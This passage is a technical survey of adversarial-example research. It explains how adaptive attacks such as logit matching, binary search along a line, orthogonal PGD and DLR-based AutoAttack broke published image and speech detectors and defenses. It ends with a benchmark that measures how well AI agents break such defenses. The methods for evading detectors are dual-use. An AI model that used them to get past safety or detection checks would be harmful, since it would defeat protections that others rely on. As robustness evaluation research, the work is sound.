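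PGD raises whatever loss the tester gives it, and the tester hopes that a higher loss means a more successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if this is always true. Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, and a tester attacks a picture of a cat by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Two altered versions of the picture might get these scores:

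| Altered picture | Cat | Dog | Frog | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | cat |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | dog |

Picture B fools the classifier and picture A does not, but A has the higher loss. An optimizer that always found the highest loss would return A, and the tester would count the cat as correctly classified under attack. More steps and restarts repaired several of the attacks on the other eight defenses, but they would not help here.

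Subtracting the cat's score from the loss fixes the problem. The loss is then −2 for A and +1 for B, and it is positive exactly when the label is wrong. This is the margin between logits that the C&W attack uses.

An attack that uses an inconsistent loss can still find adversarial examples, as the attack on the average of EMPIR's three networks did. But when such an attack fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model is robust or the loss was the problem.

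### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) bases its detector on the observation that random noise partly undoes an attack. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the network labels it a dog, adding noise tends to raise the cat logit relative to the dog logit. Noise has no such systematic effect on a natural photograph of a dog.

Let y be the label the network gives an image x, and i any other class. The detector adds random noise δ many times and measures how much ground class i gains on average:

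T(x) = E[ ( z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)ᵧ ) − ( z(x)ᵢ − z(x)ᵧ ) ]

It rejects the image if T exceeds a threshold for any class i. (The real detector also rescales T by its usual mean and spread on natural images.)

On CIFAR-10, at a bound of 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images and wrongly rejected 0.2% of natural ones. On a smaller network, it caught 91.6% of C&W images, with 4.8% false positives. Roth and colleagues then tried an attacker who knows about the noise and uses EOT, running PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks, with 4.5% false positives. They wrote that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

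The published results contained no obvious warning sign, so Tramèr and colleagues took the statistic apart:

T(x) = E[ z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)ᵧ ] + ( z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ )

The first term measures sensitivity to noise, and is large if class i tends to overtake the predicted class once noise is added. The second measures confidence, the predicted class's lead over class i without noise. Together they give the lead that the predicted class loses to noise. Some invented numbers show how different attacks fail:

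| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| C&W | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 50 | 40 | 10 |

With a threshold of 3, only the natural image passes. PGD maximizes the wrong label's lead, so the model is far more confident on its images than on natural ones. C&W searches for the smallest change that works, so its images end up just past the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the correct label. Averaging PGD over noise makes the wrong label more likely to survive noise, but that objective doesn't keep the label's lead at an ordinary size when no noise is added.

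Roth and colleagues had found that their adversarial images lay an average L2 distance of 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images. They took this to rule out a trivial explanation for the detector's success, but overconfident images would also be expected to lie farther from the boundary.

### Matching the logits of a clean image

To pass the detector, an image needs a wrong label with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Natural images of other classes already have both. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a natural image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimize

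‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

If the natural image has a dog logit of 11, the attack raises the dog logit to 11, and its objective doesn't reward going higher. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that combines ten kinds of noise needs more computation and caught 10%. Each extra kind of noise adds false alarms, so the designers had to loosen the thresholds.

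The final attack also averaged the objective over the detector's noise:

minimize E[ ‖z(x′+δ) − z(xₜ)‖² ]

Every attacked image now fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them. This 0% detection rate is below the false positive rate, so the detector flagged attacked images less often than natural ones. Roth and colleagues had also averaged their loss over the noise, but that loss rewards excess confidence.

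Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently broken the same detector in much the same way. They copied the average logits of all validation images that the network assigns to the target class, rather than the logits of a single image, and used one average for clean images and another for noisy ones. The detector caught at most 2.2% of the resulting adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%.

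Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether a better detector could use the same information. They trained a small network on the clean and noisy logits, including those from their own mimicry attack, and it caught 62.7% of the mimicry images. Once the attack also targeted this new detector, the detector caught only 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of those made to evade it. They concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. The failure was almost complete, but that conclusion is broad for a test of one CIFAR-10 network and one small detector design.

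Logit matching may not work against adversarially trained networks. Other researchers had found it hard to make such a network give one image the logits of another, so Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with one.

### A binary search instead of four loss terms

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined a noise test with a second check that was meant to catch overconfident images. Their defense is usually known by the paper's subtitle, Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The weakness is that almost every natural image has adversarial examples close by, and the defense treats this as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image. It makes two checks:

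1. Add random noise and reject the image if the predicted probabilities change too much.
2. Run a gradient attack on the image and reject it if changing the label takes too many steps.

An ordinary adversarial example lies close to the boundary and fails the noise check. If the attacker pushes it deeper into the wrong class so that it survives noise, a gradient attack needs more steps to move it out of that class, and the example fails the second check. Yu and colleagues argued that an attacker could not pass both checks at once.

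Their own attack minimized a sum of four terms:

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ is for misclassification and L₂ is for stability under noise. L₃ and L₄ are for the step count, which has no gradient because it is a whole number. They simulate a single attack step toward another class, or away from the current one, and reward images whose label that step would change. Yu and colleagues set λ to 2 or 3 so that misclassification would dominate the objective and nearly always succeed.

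At a bound of 0.1, where the changes are often visible, the detector caught at least 49% of attacks on ImageNet while rejecting 20% of natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest detection rate was 37.4%. Plots of the four terms showed L₃ staying high while L₂ fell. Yu and colleagues interpreted this as an inherent conflict, but the plots show only that this search failed to satisfy both checks. Natural images satisfy both, so the checks cannot be incompatible in general.

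Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could lower all four terms at once, and suspected that L₁ dominated the others. They also noticed that, for an attacker unaware of the detector, the margin loss succeeded 32% of the time and the cross-entropy loss only 8.5%. A gap of a few points is normal. They traced the difference to the designers' code, where PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so the length of each step depended on the gradient's size. For cross-entropy, that size can be 1 when the classifier is unsure and 0.00001 or less when it is confident.

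The detector's second check used the same program. It was supposed to measure distance to the boundary by counting steps, but the steps varied so much in length that the count was a poor measure of distance. The designers said they had left out the sign deliberately, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the defense would probably have been stronger with it.

They replaced the four-term loss with a search along a straight line. They first used 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial example x′, then considered the images between it and the original:

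x(α) = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

At α = 1 the image is deep inside the wrong class, and at α = 0 it is the original. Somewhere between, there is often an image that withstands noise but is still close enough to the boundary. Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack each time, and it sometimes missed the narrow range that worked. A binary search was faster:

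1. Test the image halfway along the remaining range.
2. If it withstands noise but needs too many steps, it is too deep, so continue in the half nearer the original.
3. If it fails the noise check but needs few steps, continue in the half nearer x′.
4. If it passes both, stop. If it fails both, make a new x′ and start again.

(The published description swaps the second and third rules, which would move the image in the wrong direction.) Halving the interval ten times locates α about as precisely as trying 1,000 evenly spaced values.

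With the original limits on the size of the change, accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The search doesn't need a gradient from the detector. It has only one number to adjust, which let the team find out why an early version failed.

### A generative classifier with one term that mattered

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) bases its defense on a generative classifier. Such a classifier models what the images of each class look like, whereas a standard one only learns to separate the classes. If adversarial examples lie outside the range of natural images, a generative classifier should assign them a low probability under every label.

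For each possible label, the defense uses one network to propose ten random codes that might describe the image. Two more networks then turn each code back into an image and a label. Four terms make up the score of a code:

score = − image error − label error + log p(code) − log q(code)

Here p is the probability of the code before the networks process the image, and q is its probability afterwards. The defense combines the ten scores into a logit for the label. A separate detector rejects the input if the resulting class probabilities are far from the average for the predicted class.

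Standard attacks did poorly against this defense. They did not reduce accuracy to 0% on MNIST even with changes of 0.5 per pixel, which are enough to turn any image grey, and running PGD for longer did not help. The team then tried random changes, which brought accuracy on MNIST below 50% after a few thousand attempts.

The random changes mattered little. The scores varied so much from run to run that the classifier mislabeled even an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabeled it. Drawing more codes would fix this but make the classifier slower.

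To build a more reliable attack, the team compared the four terms across labels and found that only the label error differed much. They ran PGD on that term alone, using 100 codes instead of ten to make the gradient less noisy. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the altered images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

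Adding the detector's own measure to the attack was slow and did not work. Matching a clean image did. The CIFAR-10 version does not process pixels directly but features from an earlier, ordinary network Φ, so the team minimized

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖²

for a clean image xₜ of another class. If the features match, every later stage receives what it would receive for a clean image, and neither the scores nor the detector can tell the difference. The attack succeeded every time. It did not need to deal with any of the defense's three networks, four terms or random codes.

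On MNIST, each adversarial image succeeded in about 90% of runs. Since the defense also mislabels a clean image in about 10% of runs, Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the defense's randomness caused the failures. When they held the random draws constant, the attack's success rate rose to 100%, and the defense's accuracy on clean images did not change. They did not determine whether some adversarial images could succeed nearly every time against the randomized version.

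### Asymmetrical adversarial training

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) trains one detector per class. The dog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to natural pictures of dogs and low scores to pictures of anything else, even after PGD has altered those other pictures to raise their scores. The training is asymmetrical because PGD alters only the pictures from other classes.

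The defense has two versions. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label has to accept it. In the generative version, the detector with the highest score determines the label, and the defense rejects the image if that score is low.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the defense's designers, Yin and colleagues, seemed to have done everything right, and at first expected the defense to withstand their attacks. The designers had tested each detector alone with increasingly strong attacks. They measured, among other things, the chance that a detector scores a random natural image of its class above a random attacked image from another class. For the first CIFAR-10 detector, this chance fell only from 92.2% to 92.0% when the attack went from 20 steps to 500. The designers had also tried the combined function from the 2017 study of detectors,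 found that attacks using it got stuck, and designed a simpler loss that worked better.

An attack using their loss first makes the classifier mislabel the image, then raises the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the dog detector gives it −4, the frog detector gives it −1, and an image needs at least 0 to pass. The attack raises the frog detector's score because it is the highest. Even if that score reaches 5, the defense still rejects the image, because it checks only the dog detector's score, which is still below 0. The attack has used part of the limited change it can make to the image on an irrelevant detector.

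The attack on the generative version used only the highest wrong-class score as its objective. This is the inconsistent loss from the cat example, since the attack can raise every detector's score by the same amount without changing the label.

An obvious repair is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the classifier's current label. But if that label changes from dog to frog during the search, the work on the dog detector is lost. The team preferred to fix a target t in advance:

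1. Raise the classifier's logit for t until it leads the others by a small margin.
2. Raise the score of detector t, returning to the first step if the margin shrinks.
3. Repeat for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 PGD steps each, and keep the best result.

For the generative version, the first step instead raises detector t's score above the other detectors' scores. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37%.

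This was the only one of the five defenses to keep a substantial share of its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues thought a better attack was unlikely to lower the figures much further. The defense consists of ordinary networks with nothing that should hide a gradient. When they doubled the number of steps and used ten restarts, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. Their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Yin and colleagues had also altered images to raise a detector's score, without tightly limiting the changes, and the results were recognizable pictures of the class, as with other robust models.

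The team acknowledged that its evaluation was still empirical, and running the same attack for longer would not reveal another flaw in the attack's objective. The team also suggested improving the defense by training the correct detector to keep its score high on altered images of its own class. The existing training only stops the wrong detectors from giving altered images high scores.

### A detector for speech

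The last of the five defenses protects speech recognition. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposes transcribing a recording twice, once in full and once using only the first part. For a natural recording, the short transcript should match the beginning of the full one. An attacker tunes the changes to make the whole recording produce a chosen sentence, so the first part alone may produce something else. In the hardest version, the defense cuts the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length.

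The designers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them close to what Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. That attack had a low success rate even though it could change the input by any amount, which is a known sign of a faulty attack. Tramèr and colleagues could not find the fault because the designers had not released the attack's code.

The team's own version added two losses, one for the full transcript and one for the short transcript. If the target sentence was "open the door", the second loss aimed the short transcript at the start of that sentence from the outset. An easy mistake is to match the short transcript to the start of the current full transcript instead. During the search, the full transcript may still be some other phrase, and the two losses then conflict. To handle random cuts, the team attacked cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at the same time, and this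 also worked for cuts between those points.

The attack produced the target sentence and evaded the detector every time. It had no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so the meaningful measure is how large they had to be. Each audio sample has 65,536 possible values. The median L∞ change was 46 with the defense and 41 without it, an increase of about 12%.

### Detector re-tests after 2020

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues looked for an attack that would work on many detectors. Testers usually minimize the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. This sum can fall because the detector's score drops far below the threshold, even while the classifier still gives the correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. As with the constant c in the C&W attack,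 there may be no single λ that works for the whole search.

Their first method, selective gradient descent, replaces the sum with a single objective at each step. It tries to fool the classifier if the image does not yet have the target label, and the detector if it does. Yin and colleagues had used the same kind of switch, but without a fixed target.

The two aims may still conflict, so that each step undoes the one before. The second method, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the conflicting part. If a is the direction that helps against the classifier and b the direction that helps against the detector, a step against the classifier follows

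a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

For an image with two pixels, let a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 0). A step along a would make the detector's score worse. The formula gives (0, 1). A small step in that direction still helps against the classifier and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

They tested four detectors with randomly chosen target labels. These are the results at a bound of 0.01, using the better of the two methods where they ran both:

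| Detector | What it checks | Attack success in original tests | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of decoy patterns planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | Activity in the network's inner layers | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
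| Steganalysis | Statistics of neighboring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At a bound of 0.031, the success rate at 5% false positives was 100% for all four. Neither method was always better. At the smaller bound, the orthogonal method succeeded 37% of the time against dense layer analysis, and the selective method 83%. Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying either method without considering the defense.

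The researchers who designed the honeypot and dense layer detectors confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detectors. The evidence against the steganalysis detector is weaker, because the attackers rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of the original classifier and tested only the simpler of its two sets of pixel statistics.

Designers have since used these attacks to test their own defenses. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Its evaluation uses the orthogonal method and PGD on a weighted sum, with BPDA for the steps that block gradients. It counts an attack as successful only if the image fools both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (October 2026), which adapts a detector built for one network to another, also ends with attacks on the classifier and detector at once.

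Independent re-tests of detectors from 2025 and 2026 seem scarce, so the evidence for these detectors comes mostly from their designers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) describes a detector that tries to recognize the many similar queries that black-box attackers have to send a model. The one adaptive attack whose results it discusses in detail succeeded only by adding a great deal of noise, and the paper argues that any other way around the detector would need just as much. Yu and colleagues had similarly inferred from their own attack's failure that attackers faced an unavoidable trade-off, but a binary search between two images got around it.

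## AutoAttack and the dispute over automated testing

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the broken defenses that testers should design a new attack for each defense. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein thought that relying on the tester's skill was part of the problem. They found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate their defenses poorly, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without expert tuning.

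Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The user supplies the model, the images and the perturbation bound, and the program sets everything else.

### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD normally uses one step size throughout, and the best size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It halves the step size when progress stalls, so it searches widely at first and then refines the best image it has found.

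In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The highest loss so far has not risen since the last check, and APGD did not halve the step size at that check.

After halving its step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. For example, with a bound of 8/255, the first 22 steps have a size of 16/255. If 16 or fewer of them raise the loss, APGD goes back to that image and continues with steps of 8/255.

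Each step also keeps part of the previous one, a common technique called momentum:

u = Proj( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + 0.75 · (u − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here η is the current step size and u is the point an ordinary PGD step would reach. If a pixel value rose by 4 in the last step and PGD would now lower it by 8, APGD changes it by 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the standard cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. But the average gain was small. The most reliable version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD reduced it to 54.0%. Changing the loss function made a larger difference, lowering average accuracy under APGD to 48.5%.

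### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓ z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ · ∇ₓ zᵢ

Suppose a model with three classes gives an image the logits 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. A second model is identical except that it multiplies every logit by 100:

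| | Original model | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3, 1, 0 | 300, 100, 0 |
| Predicted class | first | first |
| Probabilities | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Weights in the gradient | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two models always predict the same class, because multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change which one is highest. They therefore have the same adversarial examples. But the larger logits saturate the softmax, as in defensive distillation, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds all three weights to zero, which makes the gradient zero too.

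Under an L∞ bound, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one. But if the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

This happened on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective. The network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.2% under APGD with Croce and Hein's new loss. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.2%, so they had not been misled.

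The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin that the C&W attack uses, and the loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels any constant factor that multiplies all the logits. In the example, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67 for the original model and −200/300 = −0.67 for the other.

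AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, for a chosen wrong label t:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The fourth-highest logit keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target class has the third-highest logit. If the denominator were still z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, it would equal the numerator in that case, so the loss would stay at −1 and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Neither form works for a model with only two classes, which has no third logit. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, ran into this with networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks, including APGD, failed on three undefended convolutional networks, even with no limit on how much they could change the image. Numerical errors had turned the gradients into zeros. A version of the DLR loss adapted to two classes solved the problem.

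### Four attacks and one score

AutoAttack runs these attacks on each image:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps toward any wrong label.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss takes 100 steps toward each of nine wrong labels. CIFAR-10 has exactly nine; for datasets with more classes, the program picks the nine with the highest scores.
3. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat near the current image, and moves toward it. It also tries nine targets.
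4. Square Attack uses the model's scores but no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it, as the 2019 guidelines recommend. If two attacks each reduce accuracy to 50%, their combined result is 0% when they fool the model on different halves of the images and 50% when they fool it on the same half.

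The attacks mostly succeeded on the same images. On the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, running all four attacks never lowered accuracy by more than about two points beyond the best single attack. The main benefit of running all four was that the user did not need to know in advance which one would work.

### What the survey found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, they measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported. For the other model, their figure was 0.03 points higher, and its designers had used an attack that took much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its results show only this one.

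The median drop was about four points, so many of the original evaluations were only slightly too optimistic. But accuracy fell by more than ten points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The eight largest drops were as follows, with all figures showing accuracy in percent:

| Defense | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernelized manifold mapping (MNIST) | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
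| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Ensemble diversity, first model | 34.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 29.5 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| Hidden-space restriction | 32.3 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 33.9 | 0.3 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
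| Ensemble diversity, second model | 30.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 0.0 |

(All but the first row are for CIFAR-10. The L∞ bound was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.02 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the others.)

APGD with cross-entropy left the network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss at 89.5% accuracy, but APGD with DLR reduced it to 0%. FAB did not lower the k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy at all, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, lowered it to 20.4%. APGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, never trailing the best one by more than 12 percentage points in the main results.

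The two variants of adversarial training in the table kept about 70% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, slightly more than their designers had reported. Their weakness appeared only when the attack used a different loss. This is probably because training against a cross-entropy attack can teach a model to resist attacks that use that loss without making it equally resistant to others.

The survey also changed the ranking of defenses. Six CIFAR-10 models had reported accuracies of 55% to 69% at 8/255, above the 47.0% reported for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, that model's accuracy was 44.0%, and all six scored lower.

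One MNIST model has a mathematical proof that its accuracy is at least 93.32% at the bound of 0.3. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. The model's designers had reported 96.38%. AutoAttack can be checked this way on few other models.

Randomized defenses needed a modified version of AutoAttack. It uses EOT, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and leaves out FAB because FAB's images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness is enough to make them fail. Accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of nine tests.

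Several research groups did not reply to requests for their models or could not provide them, so the survey does not cover the whole field.

### Whether a fixed test is enough

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered it the best automated attack available, but insisted that no automated tool could evaluate every defense thoroughly and that testers must design adaptive attacks by hand.

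They supported this with what they called an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. For instance, rounding a network's logits to many decimal places would make its gradients zero but leave it as easy to fool as before. Square Attack would still work against this trick, but a designer could find another trick that stops Square Attack.

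This is a good argument against relying on any fixed attack, including one an expert designed by hand for an earlier defense. But it does not rule out a program that analyzes a new defense and chooses an attack to suit it.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared results. They wrote that AutoAttack had evaluated four of their thirteen defenses and had only partly broken two that they had broken completely. They did not name the four, but these defenses appear in both studies:

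| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under hand-designed attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 18.5% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0% at a bound of 0.02 | 0% at a bound of 0.01 |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

The result for k-Winners-Take-All supports their case. Part of the gap came from limited computing time, because Croce and Hein lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when they gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts. The other partly broken defense must be ME-Net, but the hand-designed attack had not completely broken it either. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version further than that attack did, though the two teams may not have tested the same networks and images.

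AutoAttack searches for images that the classifier mislabels, but not for ones that also evade a detector, so it doesn't directly apply to the five of the thirteen defenses that can reject an input.

Both teams treat a fixed set of attacks as a first check, not as proof of robustness. They disagree mainly about what a paper should report. Tramèr and colleagues wanted evaluations to focus entirely on adaptive attacks, with standard attacks moved to an appendix. But when each defense is tested with a different custom attack, the scores are hard to compare because they also depend on the skill of each attack's designer.

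### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for a model, so a stronger attack can correct the AutoAttack score. By 2022, it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022).

AutoAE, a program that chooses which attacks to combine, was designed to improve on AutoAttack. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional images per step of computation. If one attack breaks 20 more images in 100 steps and another breaks 30 more in 300, AutoAE adds the first because it breaks twice as many per step.

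They proved that this simple rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible success rate on the model used to build the set. The guarantee covers only combinations of the attacks the program can choose from, so a new kind of attack could still do better.

Liu and colleagues built one set of attacks for L∞ changes and another for L2 changes, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model for each. They ran these sets, without further tuning, on 45 leading RobustBench models. In 44 cases, the new sets did at least as well as existing ones, and in 29 they found a lower accuracy than anyone had before. The leaderboard scores were therefore still upper bounds on robustness, even for models that many people had attacked.

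Talluri raises a different objection, that a leaderboard score covers only one way of measuring changes to an image. He cites a study that attacked 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the researchers counted the worst result for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. The study does not invalidate the RobustBench scores, but a high score under an L∞ bound of 8/255 is weak evidence of robustness to rotated images or larger changes.

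### Searching for an attack

A program can do part of the work of designing an adaptive attack. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts tend to combine the same few elements: an attack algorithm with its settings, a loss function, and a way around whatever blocks the gradient. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for a good combination:

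1. Try replacing each part of the network with a BPDA stand-in, then try removing parts altogether. Keep the version that is easiest to attack.
2. Test 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images.
3. Keep the best quarter, test them on twice as many images, and repeat until one is left.
4. Set aside the images this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the rest.

The tool uses the simplified network only to produce images. It then tests every image on the real defense, so a poor simplification can waste time but cannot make a failed attack count as a success.

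Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 models. For ten of them, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack had. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two tools' results differed by at most 0.1 points. The largest gains were on detectors, randomized models and defenses that hide their gradients, where experts had also found that standard attacks failed.

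For three defenses, hand-designed attacks provide a comparison:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Automated search | Hand-designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 77.6% | 26.9% | 31.6% |

The k-Winners-Take-All network seems to be the one that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 5.4%, compared with 18.5% for the network in Croce and Hein's survey, so some of the earlier gap probably came from testing different networks. Yao and colleagues had also removed the gradient-estimating attack already known to break this defense, to see whether the search could find another way to break it, and it nearly did.

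The other two defenses reject suspicious inputs. On Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the search succeeded with a fairly weak attack, whose images were not overconfident and so did not trigger the detector. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same kind of image by binary search. On confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which rejects images that the model labels with low confidence, the search did better than the defense's designers. It needed a sequence of eight attacks to do so; the usual three left robust accuracy at 39.5%.

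The search can also fail because it stops too early. Another k-Winners-Take-All network, tested at a bound of 4/255, kept 64.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.6% under the attack the search found. With a longer time limit for each image, the search found an attack that reduced accuracy to 17.7%, but that attack took 38 hours to run, compared with less than three for AutoAttack.

Yao and colleagues accepted that their tool could only recombine known techniques. They thought that inventing a new kind of attack was a creative task beyond the automated methods of the time, and left it to experts.

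### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs, is not limited to a fixed list of attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents could break published defenses without human help. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defenses but only 37% of real ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercise-style defenses and 30% of the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke almost as many of the exercise-style defenses (75%) but only 13% of the real ones.

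To build the test, the team narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defenses with public code, according to an earlier version of the paper from March 2025 (Carlini, Rando and colleagues). Most of that code would not run even after several hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The 24 exercises came from a Google self-study course, which used versions of published defenses rewritten to be short and easy to analyze.

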